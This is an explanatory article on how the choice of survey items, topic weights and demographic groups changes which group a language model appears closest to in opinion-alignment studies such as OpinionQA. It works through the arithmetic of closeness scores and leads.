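# How the Choice of Survey Questions and Demographic Groups Affects Which Group a Language Model Appears Closest To

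## How surveys are used to name the group a language model is closest to

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions of opinion as well as fact. Opinion questions have no correct answers, so researchers compare a model's responses with those people give in public opinion surveys. They then report which part of the population the model most resembles, such as liberals or people on low incomes.

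A survey asks every respondent the same questions with the same fixed answer options. A question with its options is called an item. For example, in a survey of 5,119 American adults, Pew Research Center (2026) asked how much people had heard or read about artificial intelligence and offered the options "a lot", "a little" and "nothing at all". The survey organisation also records each respondent's traits, such as age, income and party, and gives each respondent a weight. Weights correct for a sample that doesn't match the population. If too few people without a degree took part, each of those who did counts for more than one person. Anyone with the answers, traits and weights can calculate a group's answer distribution on an item, which is the weighted share of its members who chose each option.

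Pew runs its surveys on the American Trends Panel, a standing panel of about 10,000 people. It recruits them by writing to randomly chosen addresses, pays them, and supplies tablets to households without internet access. Before a question reaches the panel, Pew tries out its wording in focus groups and test interviews. The surveys appeal to people who study language models in large part because Pew has already picked topics of public interest, worked on the wording, and collected thousands of human answers sorted by demographic trait. Multiple-choice questions also need little change to become prompts.

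### From a poll to a closeness score

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) turned 15 American Trends Panel polls from 2017 to 2021 into a dataset named OpinionQA. Its items cover guns, privacy, gender, trust in science and family life, among other topics. The paper reports 1,498 items, though the poll-by-poll counts in its appendix add up to 1,506. It compares language models with the US public as a whole and with 60 demographic groups within it, each defined by a single trait such as "Democrat" or "aged 65 and over". *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes OpinionQA as the foundational contribution in this line of work, and several later studies reuse its items.

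The comparison included nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now several generations old. Four were base models, which had only learned to continue text from the internet. Their developers had trained the other five further on demonstrations or ratings from people to make them more useful and agreeable, a process usually called tuning on human feedback.

A person picks one option. A language model produces something richer, a probability for every possible next piece of text. Santurkar and colleagues showed each model an item with lettered options and read off the probability that the next thing it would produce was "A", "B", "C" and so on. They set the refusal option aside and rescaled the rest to add up to one. Suppose a model gives A to D the probabilities 0.40, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.08, with the remaining 0.20 going to refusal and to text that is no option at all. Dividing each by their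 sum, 0.80, gives an answer distribution of 0.50, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. (OpenAI's interface returned only the 100 likeliest continuations and AI21's only ten. When a letter was missing from the list, the researchers gave it the largest probability it could have had.)

The model and the group now each have a distribution over the same options, and the remaining step is to measure how far apart the distributions are. OpinionQA uses the 1-Wasserstein distance, also known as the earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a row of sand piles, one per option and one step apart, the distance is the least work needed to turn one row into the other, where work is the amount of sand times the number of steps it moves. This measure takes the order of the options into account. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer to the group than one that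 answers "not at all". A measure that ignores order, such as total variation, would put both models at the same distance.

On an item with N options the largest possible distance is N − 1, all the sand moved from one end to the other. Dividing by that figure puts every item on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracting from one turns distance into closeness. The closeness score of a model m and a group g is the average over all n items in the pool:

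closeness(m, g) = (1/n) × Σ [ 1 − W(q) / (N(q) − 1) ]

Here W(q) is the distance between the model's and the group's answer distributions on item q, and N(q) is the number of options on that item, not counting refusal. If the last option is a hedge, such as "neither", it goes in the middle of the scale. Santurkar and colleagues call the result alignment, or representativeness when the model's answers are unprompted. The score is 1 when the two distributions match on every item.

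Take one four-option item, the model distribution from above and two invented groups:

| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not too much | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Group X | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Group Y | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Matching group X requires moving 0.20 out of the model's first pile, 0.15 of it by one step and 0.05 by two. The work is 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25. Dividing by 3 gives 0.083, so the closeness on this item is 0.917. Matching group Y requires moving 0.40 out of the first pile, 0.05 of it by one step, 0.20 by two and 0.15 by three. The work is 0.05 + 0.40 + 0.45 = 0.90. Dividing by 3 gives 0.30, so the closeness is 0.70. X is the closest group, with a lead (its score minus the runner-up's) of 0.217. The choice of distance measure can affect such a ranking, so "closeness score" will always mean the 1-Wasserstein version.

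### The 2023 rankings

Averaged over the whole item pool, leads are far smaller than in the invented example. These are the scores that Santurkar and colleagues published for political ideology, for two of the base models and the two most recent OpenAI models they tested:

| | ada (base) | davinci (base) | text-davinci-002 (tuned) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
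| Conservative | 0.810 | 0.773 | 0.748 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.763 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.767 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.768 | 0.761 | 0.711 |

All four base models were closest to moderates and, among the income groups, to people earning less than $30,000. The two tuned models in the table were closest to liberals and to people earning $100,000 or more. This shift is the paper's best-known result, usually summarized as "human feedback makes models liberal and wealthy".

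The full set of scores supports a narrower claim, that only these two of the five tuned models shifted in this way. AI21's tuned model and OpenAI's text-davinci-001 both remained closest to moderates and the lowest income group, though text-davinci-001 scored 0.716 for moderates and 0.715 for liberals. The small text-ada-001 was closest to conservatives, also by only 0.001.

The closest group's lead is also small for the two models that did move. For text-davinci-002, liberals score 0.767, moderates 0.763 and the very liberal 0.761. On a four-option item, a lead of 0.004 equals shifting about 1.2 percentage points of probability by one option. Liberals have a clearer lead for text-davinci-003, where their score of 0.721 is 0.010 above the very liberal and 0.016 above moderates. Scores differ even less across income groups. For text-davinci-002, the highest earners score 0.764 and the lowest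 0.758.

A ranking of groups shows which group a model is closest to, but not how close it is or whether another model is closer. Liberals are the highest-scoring group for text-davinci-003 and only the fourth highest for ada, a much smaller base model, yet ada scores higher with liberals (0.798 against 0.721). Text-davinci-003 scores lower than ada with every group, partly because it tends to put nearly all its probability on a single option.

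### Default answers and persona prompting

All of these scores describe a model's default answers, which it gives when the prompt contains the survey question but nothing about who is answering. Santurkar and colleagues also tested persona prompting, in which the prompt assigns the model to a group, for instance by telling it to pretend to be a Democrat. This measures how well a model can imitate a group. A model could in principle imitate every group well even if its default answers were closest to those of one group.

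The study tested three ways of naming the group in the prompt, using 500 questions on which the 22 groups often disagree, and for each question counted only the wording that worked best. Even with this generous scoring, the gains were modest. Most models moved somewhat closer to the named group, but by a similar amount for nearly all groups, so the groups they had matched poorly were still matched less well than the others.

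Recent persona studies use quite different prompts. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) asks a model for the distribution of opinion in a population defined by ideology, gender and race together. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), a persona study on Pew data, replacing the entire demographic identity under natural prompting changed the model's answers by less than 2% of their error. Neither result shows which group a model is closest to when the prompt doesn't name one.

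The two kinds of test are not fully distinct, because any prompt gives some hint of a setting. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports a small exploratory check with six models and 30 items. Telling the models to answer as a student changed their average distance from Democrats by only 0.008. A partisan cue in the prompt increased that distance by 0.47, roughly thirteen times the largest shift from any ordinary civilian persona. A default measurement therefore also has to keep political cues out of the rest of the prompt.

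### Newer models

Few studies have repeated the default measurement on newer models with the same items and formula. The nearest match is in an appendix to *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026), a study of how narrow extra training affects a model's politics. As a baseline, Graham and colleagues ran the OpinionQA items on an unmodified GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that has since been superseded. It scored 0.717 with liberals, 0.709 with Democrats, 0.688 with all respondents, 0.662 with Republicans and 0.660 with conservatives.

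The gap between the parties is 0.047, slightly wider than the 0.039 for text-davinci-003, so on this evidence the liberal lean of 2023 has persisted. Graham and colleagues found GPT-4.1 closer to liberals than to conservatives. But they report no figure for moderates, who were the second-closest group to text-davinci-002 after liberals, so their results don't show which ideological group is closest to GPT-4.1.

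In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave 43 models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, 46 policy items from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 US voters. They then placed the voters and models on the same scale from Democratic to Republican. Every model fell on the Democratic side, ranging from well to the left of the average strong Democrat to slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat. The prompt told each model to pretend to be a US voter, without specifying a group, and the answers were largely the same when that instruction was removed.

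They also compared base and tuned versions of three model families. The base versions sat mostly near the political centre and the tuned ones near strong Democrats, which is the direction of the 2023 shift and a good deal larger. I would not read these positions as closeness scores, though: a place on a line summarises which side a model takes, and leaves out how well its answers match the spread of answers inside a group. -->

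Comparisons that don't use opinion surveys can give different results. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compared the default labels that openly available models gave in annotation tasks with those of human annotators. All the models were closest to White and college-educated annotators, and the base models were on average 0.089 closer to White than to Black annotators. In contrast, the four base models tested on OpinionQA all scored higher with Black respondents than with White respondents (0.796 versus 0.784 for davinci, for example). The two studies used different models as well as different material, so the reversal can't be attributed to the questions alone.

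### What the researcher settles beforehand

Researchers make several decisions before computing any score, starting with which survey items to include. OpinionQA leaves out items whose wording depends on an earlier answer. It also splits lists into separate items, so a question about how much each of ten things affects a person's happiness counts ten times in the average. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a much smaller pool, keeping only the OpinionQA items on which two groups' most common answers differ. This left 200 items for comparing the political parties.

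Because each question counts once, a topic's weight depends on how many questions the survey pool has about it, often without anyone choosing that weight. OpinionQA has 198 questions on news, social media, data and privacy, 73 on guns, 19 on immigration and 4 on abortion. A researcher could average within each topic first and then across topics, as Santurkar and colleagues do when they check whether a model is closest to the same group across topics.

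The result also depends on which population supplies the human answers. OpinionQA uses only American respondents. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) compares models with people in different countries and finds that each model's scores differ significantly between countries, even for GPT-5, which had the highest average at 0.862. The comparison group also matters within one country. Aldahoul and colleagues found that models that look very liberal compared with US voters look moderate compared with Supreme Court justices.

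The last decision is how to divide people into groups. Text-davinci-002 is closest to liberals among the five ideology groups, but across all 60 groups its highest score is with agnostics, at 0.770.

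## How a small share of the questions decides which group comes first

A closeness score is an average over items, so the gap between two closeness scores is an average too. Write d(m, A) for the normalised distance between model m and group A on one item, that is, W / (N − 1). Subtracting group B's score from group A's cancels the ones in the formula and leaves:

lead of A over B = (1/n) × Σ [ d(m, B) − d(m, A) ]

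Each item contributes one term, the amount by which the model is nearer to A than to B on that item. The term is negative when the model is nearer to B.

The groups' own answers put a ceiling on each term. Distances of this kind obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The distance from the model to B therefore can't exceed the distance from the model to A plus the distance from A to B, and the same holds with A and B swapped. It follows that

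| d(m, B) − d(m, A) | ≤ d(A, B)

and the right-hand side doesn't depend on the model at all. Suppose 62% of A and 60% of B answer yes to a yes/no question. Whatever a model answers, it can't be more than 0.02 closer to one group than to the other. If the figures are 80% and 30%, the ceiling is 0.50, and that one item can count for as much as 25 items of the 62-to-60 kind.

The term reaches its ceiling when both groups lie on the same side of the model, as the invented groups X and Y did above. The model leaned further towards "a great deal" than X did, and X leaned further than Y, so the term of 0.217 is the whole distance between X and Y. The term is smaller when the model falls between the two groups. If the model gives yes a probability of 0.55, halfway between the groups' 80% and 30%, the term is zero even though the groups are far apart.

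Over a whole survey, there is fairly little room for a model to be much closer to one group than to another. Santurkar and colleagues also scored each of their 60 groups against the US public as a whole, and every group came out closer to the public than any of the nine models did. The groups are therefore clustered together, with the models some way outside the cluster.

### Dropping five items out of a hundred

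Suppose groups A and B answer alike on 80 items in a pool of 100, so those items don't affect which group leads. Of the other 20, twelve favour A by 0.10 each and eight favour B by 0.10 each. The sum is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, and dividing by 100 gives A a lead of 0.004, the same as the lead of liberals over moderates for text-davinci-002. Dropping five of the items that favour A changes the sum to 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1, so B leads by about 0.001 over the remaining 95 items, even though the model's answers are the same.

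Dropping five items at random would almost never change which group comes first. Dropping four of the twelve items that favour A only produces a tie, so all five would have to come from those twelve, which happens in about one in 95,000 random draws from the 100. However, if the 100 items are themselves treated as a random sample of possible questions, A's lead is slightly less than one standard error. Researchers also seldom drop items at random. They leave out a topic, an answer format or a type of list question, and items that share a topic or a format can easily favour the same group.

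The lead is the product of two numbers, the share of items that separate the groups (0.20 here) and the average term on those items (0.02). A rule that selects for disagreement raises the share and makes the lead larger. A rule that removes more of one group's favourable items than the other's changes the average term, and with it possibly the sign:

| Items kept | Number | Favour A | Favour B | Lead of A |
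|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 12 | 8 | 0.004 |
| The separating items and 13 others | 33 | 12 | 8 | 0.012 |
| Only the separating items | 20 | 12 | 8 | 0.020 |
| Three quarters, with proportional losses | 75 | 9 | 6 | 0.004 |
| Three quarters, with most losses on A's side | 75 | 6 | 7 | −0.001 |

Two groups rarely answer a question exactly alike, and differences that are tiny on each question can matter if many of them favour the same group. Suppose each of the 80 "neutral" items favoured B by 0.005. Together they would add 0.4 to B's side and cancel A's lead. The groups would then tie over all 100 items, but a researcher who kept only the 20 divisive items would find A ahead by an average of 0.020 per item.

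The same arithmetic gives a sense of how fragile the 2023 rankings are. Multiplying a lead by the 1,498 items in OpinionQA gives the total surplus behind it. Dividing that by 0.10 gives the number of items, each favouring the closest group by 0.10, whose removal would produce a tie with the runner-up:

| Model | Closest group and runner-up | Lead | Total surplus | Items to remove for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
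| text-ada-001 | Conservative, moderate | 0.001 | 1.5 | 15 |
| text-davinci-001 | Moderate, liberal | 0.001 | 1.5 | 15 |
| text-davinci-002 | Liberal, moderate | 0.004 | 6.0 | 60 |
| text-davinci-003 | Liberal, very liberal | 0.010 | 15.0 | 150 |
| ada | Moderate, very conservative | 0.011 | 16.5 | 165 |

The 0.10 figure is an assumption, and the published scores have only three decimals, so the true count for text-davinci-002 could be between about 45 and 75. Even so, 60 items is 4% of the pool, which has more than that on guns alone.

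### How many items separate two groups in practice

Liu and colleagues needed questions with opposing answers so that they could train models towards one group or the other. In the main text, they require the two groups' most common answers to differ. In the appendix, they also require that the question have two to five ordered options and that the two answers lie on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint. A question fails this stricter rule if most of one group answers "very harmful" and most of the other "somewhat harmful".

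Most of OpinionQA's 1,498 items fell away:

| Trait | Groups compared | Items kept | Share of 1,498 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | Democrats and Republicans, each with leaners | 200 | 13% |
| Education | College graduates; high school or less | 156 | 10% |
| Religion | Evangelical Protestants; everyone else | 104 | 7% |

Requiring ordered options also removes items, whether or not the groups disagree on them, so the shares among eligible items are somewhat higher than these.

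The counts don't measure how many items move a closeness score, because an item can pass the rule and barely affect the score. If 51% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans say yes, the majority answers differ, but the term can be at most 0.02. Liu and colleagues plotted the answer distributions for 100 of the party items and found that the two parties look much alike on many of them. Some items that fail the rule can still affect the score a good deal. If 90% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans say yes, the majority answers match, yet the term can be as large as 0.35.

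The published party scores suggest that many items are of this second sort, where the two majorities agree and only their sizes differ. Text-davinci-003 is 0.039 closer to Democrats than to Republicans, a total surplus of about 58 over 1,498 items. If the 200 separating items accounted for all of it, each would have to favour Democrats by 0.29 on average, which is hard to reconcile with the similar distributions that Liu and colleagues found on many of them. Much of the gap must therefore come from items of the second sort. The gap doesn't depend on a handful of questions, since cancelling it would mean removing nearly 600 that each favour Democrats by 0.10.

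The top two groups in an ideology ranking are usually neighbours, such as liberals and moderates. Neighbouring groups probably differ on fewer questions than Democrats and Republicans do, and by smaller amounts. A small share of the questions can therefore decide which of two similar groups comes first, even when the general direction of the model's lean is well established.

### What each selection rule does to the lead

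Even keeping every item involves a choice about which questions count. Santurkar and colleagues changed Pew's questions as little as they could, but they had first picked the polls to cover topics that might matter to users of language models. The pool also mixes opinions with facts about people's lives. One item asks how many of the guns in the respondent's home are kept loaded, and another asks whether the respondent has been passed over for promotion because of having children. Groups may well differ on such items because their members live differently. A model has no home or job, but its answer to either item counts as much as its answer on whether the government should limit the number of Chinese students.

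A researcher can instead keep only contentious items, as Santurkar and colleagues did when they chose 500 items, about a third of the pool, for persona prompting. If a subset of that size keeps all the items that separate A from B, the lead grows roughly threefold, as in the second row of the 100-item table. However, their subset was defined by disagreements among 22 groups, including Republicans, Asian Americans and Jews, and an item that divides religions or races may not divide liberals from moderates. A general list of contentious items can therefore leave out some of those that determine which of two particular groups comes first.

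"Contentious" can also mean that people disagree within each group, which differs from disagreement between groups. If every group splits 50–50 on a yes/no question, the question is as divisive as possible but doesn't separate the groups. Hong, Caldas and Liu (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings*, reused 498 of the contentious items in a persona-prompting study of GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model. For each item and group, they collected repeated model answers and tested whether the human and model answers could have come from the same distribution. One of their two tests pools the answers, randomly reassigns them to the human and model sets many times, and checks how often this produces a mismatch as large as the real one.

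With that test, the model's answers differed detectably from those of every group on at least 75% of the items. The share of groups it failed to match rose from around 0.35 on items where people largely agreed to 1 on the items with the most divided answers. A pool of contentious questions is therefore likely to lower every group's score, whether or not it changes their order. The 75% figure doesn't measure how far the model is from the groups, because this kind of test detects smaller differences as the number of answers grows.

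A more targeted rule is to choose questions because they separate the groups being compared. Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, did this for men and women with the World Values Survey, a questionnaire run in many countries. They ranked its questions by the relative difference between men's and women's average answers and set aside those about demographics and memberships. Two sections stood out, one on social values and stereotypes and one on ethical norms, with 68 questions in total. The human answers came from 45,995 men and 51,130 women.

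The researchers put these items to four models without assigning a gender. Their measure was the logarithm of the share of men who gave the model's answer, minus the logarithm of the share of women who did, averaged over items. A negative result means that the model's answers are more typical of women. All four averages were negative and tiny:

| Model | Average log ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|
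| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −0.014 | 0.302 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.026 | 0.060 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | −0.038 | 0.175 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.047 | 0.003 |

Only GPT-4o-mini's lean was statistically distinguishable from zero. An average of −0.047 would result if 40% of men and 42% of women gave the model's answer on every item. These questions were chosen to bring out a difference between the sexes, so the lean would probably be even smaller over the full questionnaire.

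Zhang and colleagues also counted items, and the same answers gave quite a different result. GPT-4o-mini was closer to women than to men on 19 more of the 68 items than the reverse, a margin of 28 percentage points. The count assigns an item to women once the model's answer is about 2% more common among them in relative terms, so a small difference counts as much as a large one. Selecting items that separate the groups and then counting them this way makes a weak lean look strong.

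Many filters remove questions for reasons unrelated to disagreement. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) used the World Values Survey to compare persona prompting with fine-tuning (extra training on text from a group's members). They kept only questions that make sense on their own and are not specific to a country, so that every item could use one prompt format. This left 193 of the 259 items in their topic list. A later analysis required average answers, so they left out another 18 items whose options have no order.

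The losses were uneven. Social values fell from 45 items to 22, and an index of postmaterialism (whether people put self-expression above economic and physical security) lost all six of its items. Perceptions of security kept all 21, and ethical values went from 23 to 22. Zhang and colleagues found the largest differences between men and women in the social values and ethical values sections, which together lost 24 of 68 items, or 35%, against 22% for the rest of the questionnaire. The reason is probably practical. In the social values section, 20 items are entries in lists from which respondents choose, for example, up to five qualities that children should learn at home, and it is hard to ask about one such entry by itself.

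Williams and colleagues were not ranking groups by their closeness to a model's default answers, so their filter did not affect a result of that kind. But anyone who uses their 193 items to ask whether a model is closer to men or to women has fewer of the questions most likely to decide the answer. The filter alone does not show whether the missing items would have favoured men or women. Finding out requires comparing the lead with and without those items, wherever they can be put to the model in some form.

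### Divisive questions or the whole pool

There are two good reasons to select divisive questions. First, when a lead is averaged over the whole pool, its size depends on how many of the questions the groups agree on. Adding another 100 such questions to the worked example would halve A's lead to 0.002, though the model would be just as partial as before. Second, someone worried about political slant cares mostly about questions on which political groups disagree. A model that sides with one party on nearly all of those has a clear lean, even if averaging in hundreds of questions on family life and digital assistants shrinks the measured lead to the third decimal place.

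Liu and colleagues' agreement score uses only the questions on which the two groups' majority answers differ. It divides the number on which the model gives group 1's majority answer by the number on which it gives either group's. If the model in the 100-item example chose A's majority answer on the 12 items that favour A and B's on the other eight, its agreement score would be 0.60. The same model could then be described as agreeing with A on 60% of disputed questions or as 0.004 closer to A, and most readers would take the first for a much bigger finding.

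The drawback of selecting questions is that the result holds only for the kind selected. Liu and colleagues warn that comparing majority answers can make groups appear more different than their full answer distributions are. When they repeated their main analysis with full distributions, the overall conclusions held, but the ranking of their training methods by how much they amplified an imbalance could change. The selected pools also differ from trait to trait. A model's closest party would be based on 200 questions and its closest religious group on a different set of 104, so the two findings don't describe one consistent set of opinions. Selection also tends to narrow the range of topics.

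A small selected pool of questions also gives more weight to answering habits unrelated to opinion. Before any training, the three base models in the same study chose the first option on at least 94.9% of the items in every question set, and the researchers declined to interpret those answers as preferences. An agreement score for such a model would mostly measure how often each group's majority answer was listed first.

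Pew picks matters of public interest, so the full pool isn't an average over everyday topics either. If a group leads over all 1,498 questions, the model resembles that group more across what Pew asked in 15 polls. A result from the 200 questions on which the two parties' majorities are opposed can support the claim that a model sides with Democrats on those questions, but it is weak evidence of how much closer the model is to Democrats on the other 1,298.

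## How the closest group changes between topics and between questionnaires

A survey's topics can favour different groups, and the closest group over the whole survey then depends on how much each topic counts. The lead of one group over another is a weighted sum of its leads on the separate topics:

lead of A over B = Σ w(t) × L(t)

Here L(t) is A's lead on topic t, and w(t) is the topic's weight, with the weights adding up to one. When every item counts equally, as in the usual closeness score, a topic's weight is its share of the items.

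Santurkar and colleagues sorted the OpinionQA items by hand into 23 broad topics. The largest topic, which covers news, social media, data and privacy, has 198 items, or 13% of the pool. Discrimination has 62 items (4%) and religion has 12 (0.8%). If every topic counted equally, each would have a weight of 1/23, or 4.3%. Discrimination's weight would hardly change, but the largest topic's would fall by two thirds and religion's would grow more than fivefold.

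The group that comes first can depend on whether every item or every topic counts equally. Suppose group A leads by an average of 0.010 on the 62 discrimination items, and group B leads by an average of 0.004 on the 198 news items. If all 260 items count equally, B comes first by 0.0007, because its total lead on news (198 × 0.004 = 0.79) is larger than A's total lead on discrimination (62 × 0.010 = 0.62). If the two topics count equally, A comes first by 0.003.

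Weighting topics equally requires someone to decide where one topic ends and the next begins. OpinionQA's crime and security topic has 89 items, 73 of them about guns. Santurkar and colleagues also provide 40 finer categories, and weighting those equally would make three items on the military count as much as the 73 on guns. An item can also belong to several topics, and it counts in each. Counting every item once weights a subject by how many questions Pew asked about it, while counting every topic once makes the weights depend on how the researchers labeled the questions, and neither has much to do with what people ask language models about.

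### How often the same group comes first

Santurkar and colleagues calculated a consistency score to find out whether a model is closest to the same group on every topic. For a trait such as income, they first found the model's closest group with all topics weighted equally. They then took the share of topics on which that group also came first:

consistency = (topics on which the overall closest group comes first) / (all topics)

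Santurkar and colleagues averaged this share across traits such as religion, income and ideology. A model scores 1 if, for every trait, the same group is closest on every topic. The nine models scored between 0.388 and 0.622. Text-davinci-003 scored 0.575, equivalent to about 13 topics out of 23. If the closest group were random on every topic, the score would be about 0.24, assuming all twelve traits count equally. The models therefore score well above chance, but Santurkar and colleagues describe their answers as "a patchwork of disparate opinions".

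Religion is one topic that goes against the overall result. Over the whole pool, text-davinci-002 was closest to liberals and, among groups defined by religious attendance, to people who never go to services. But on religion, both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closest to conservatives. This barely affects the overall average because only 12 of the 1,498 items are about religion. Text-davinci-003 is on average 0.038 closer to liberals than to conservatives, which adds up to about 57 over all the items. Even if every religion item favoured conservatives by 0.10, together they would have lowered that total only from about 58 to 57.

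The consistency score ignores how close the contest is on each topic. If a group loses a topic by 0.0001, the topic counts against consistency as much as if the group had lost by 0.1. A model can therefore get a low score because its leanings really do change between topics, or because it is almost equally close to all the groups and tiny differences decide the order. The published closeness scores suggest that near-ties account for part of the variation. The table sets each model's consistency next to the difference between its highest and lowest closeness scores among six education groups and among five income groups:

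| Model | Consistency | Range across education groups | Range across income groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 0.622 | 0.035 | 0.026 |
| j1-grande | 0.612 | 0.039 | 0.031 |
| j1-jumbo | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.031 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta | 0.575 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.575 | 0.032 | 0.016 |
| davinci | 0.562 | 0.026 | 0.024 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.502 | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| text-davinci-001 | 0.405 | 0.002 | 0.006 |
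| text-ada-001 | 0.388 | 0.016 | 0.011 |

The three least consistent models are also the three with the smallest ranges. For text-davinci-001, all six education groups score between 0.712 and 0.714, so it would be surprising if the same group came first on most topics. The comparison covers only nine models and two traits, but it is a reason not to read a consistency score of 0.405 as evidence of contradictory opinions.

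The closest group can also change between topics by chance, especially when topics have few items. In the 100-item example from earlier, 12% of the items favoured A by 0.10 and 8% favoured B by the same amount. Suppose every topic's items are drawn at random from this same mix. If a tie counts as half, A would come first on about 62% of topics the size of religion, 76% of topics the size of discrimination and 90% of topics the size of news. The consistency score would be well below 1 even though the model's lean is the same on every topic.

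Santurkar and colleagues partly make up for this in a chart of the closest group on each topic, where the size of each dot shows the ratio between the best and worst group scores. This helps identify topics where all the groups are about equally close. The dot size doesn't show the closest group's lead over the runner-up, which can be tiny even when the worst group is far behind.

### Whether a few topics predict the rest

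Researchers often test a model on a few subjects and describe the result as the model's general closeness to a culture or political side. This generalization is valid only if closeness on some subjects predicts closeness on others. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) calls this assumption extrapolability.

Khan and colleagues tested it with the Values Survey Module, a 24-question survey that scores countries on six cultural dimensions devised by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. The dimensions are power distance (acceptance of unequal power), individualism, masculinity, avoidance of uncertainty, long-term orientation and indulgence. Human scores on all six were available for 65 countries. They divided these countries at random into five sets of 13 and assigned each set to a different model: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1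 405B or Mistral Large. A persona prompt told the model to imagine being a person from the country and to answer convincingly from that perspective. They asked each question three times and averaged the answers.

They then clustered the countries by their scores on all six dimensions, once for the human data and once for the models' answers, to get two reference clusterings. Next, they repeated this with every possible subset of the dimensions, including the six single dimensions, the 15 pairs and the 20 sets of three. They compared each result with its reference using the adjusted Rand index, which is based on how many pairs of countries are together in both clusterings or apart in both. The index is 1 for identical clusterings and around 0 when they agree no more than random ones would.

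In both the human data and the models' answers, agreement with the reference was near chance when only a few dimensions were included and rose above 0.8 when most were. Agreement also depended on which dimensions were included. In the human data, subsets with indulgence matched the reference better than those without it, and subsets with masculinity matched it worse. In the models' answers, including uncertainty avoidance raised agreement the most, and including long-term orientation lowered it the most.

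Khan and colleagues describe this as incoherence between evaluated and held-out dimensions, but their design doesn't hold any out, because the reference clustering uses all six dimensions, including those in the subset. A clustering based on five dimensions uses five of the reference's six, so a score above 0.8 is weak evidence that those five predict the sixth. A held-out test would cluster the countries on, say, three dimensions and compare the result with a clustering on the other three. The overlap does make the result for small subsets more striking, because a single dimension recovers the reference hardly better than chance even though the reference includes it.

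The test measures whether the same countries resemble each other on different dimensions, not which country a model's default answers are closest to. The clustering of the models' answers also combines five models, because no model answered for all 65 countries. Two countries could therefore end up in different clusters because GPT-4o answered for one and Llama for the other.

The human result may be more useful here. If countries that are alike on one dimension can differ on another, even a model that copied one country perfectly could look close to quite different countries on a narrow questionnaire. Suppose a model gives exactly country A's answers, and country B answers like A on individualism but differently on everything else. On a questionnaire about individualism alone, the model would look about equally close to both countries, and a little noise in the answers would decide which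 ranked first.

### Two ways of measuring left and right

Political attitudes tend to correlate with each other more than Hofstede's dimensions do. Someone who knows a voter's views on taxes and guns can often guess the voter's view on climate policy. A political questionnaire might therefore give much the same result whichever items it contains. Several studies can be used to check this, although they use different models and reference groups, and some don't compare models with groups of people.

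Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, compared two sets of statements, 89 in total, on the same 11 models. The first was the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz whose publishers have documented little about how they wrote or tested its items. Some items have no clear bearing on politics, such as one on whether astrology explains many things, and others use loaded wording. The second set consisted of the items on political leaning from the questionnaire that the World Values Survey shares with the European Values Study.

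Two of the researchers labelled each statement by whether agreeing with it is left-wing or right-wing, and by whether it concerns economics or culture. Their labels agreed well (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.77 for left or right and 0.76 for economics or culture). The researchers gave the models each statement in its original wording, in a paraphrase and in a version with the opposite political meaning, and asked about it in ten different ways. A second program classified the answers, which were mostly free text, as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated.

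The score subtracts the share of disagreement from the share of agreement, separately for left-wing and right-wing statements, and then combines the two:

lean = (net agreement with right-wing statements − net agreement with left-wing statements) / 2

The lean runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right). A model that agrees with 70% of left-wing statements and rejects 20% has a net agreement of 0.50 on the left. If it also agrees with 40% of right-wing statements and rejects 50%, its net agreement on the right is −0.10, and its lean is −0.30. A model that agrees with everything scores zero, so a habit of agreeing does not look like a political position.

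No model was clearly on the right with either questionnaire. Models tuned to follow instructions were to the left of their base versions, GPT-4 was near the centre, and GPT-3.5 leaned strongly to the left. Compared with the World Values Survey items, the Political Compass Test exaggerated the lean of GPT-3.5 and the cultural lean of three other models. The left-to-right order of the models also changed between questionnaires, and Faulborn and colleagues report a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.60 for culture and 0.71 for economics. Eleven models form 55 pairs, so if there were no ties, the two questionnaires put 11 pairs in opposite order on culture and eight on economics.

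Two items on welfare show how this can happen. GPT-3.5 agreed with the Political Compass statement that people who refuse available work shouldn't expect society's support, which counts as right-wing. It also agreed with the World Values Survey statement that the government should do more to ensure that everyone is provided for, which counts as left-wing. Many people would accept both statements, though Faulborn and colleagues describe the two responses as opposites. The statements cover different parts of the welfare question, so a questionnaire that includes only one of them measures only that part. The right-wing response came from the Political Compass, although that test exaggerated GPT-3.5's left lean overall.

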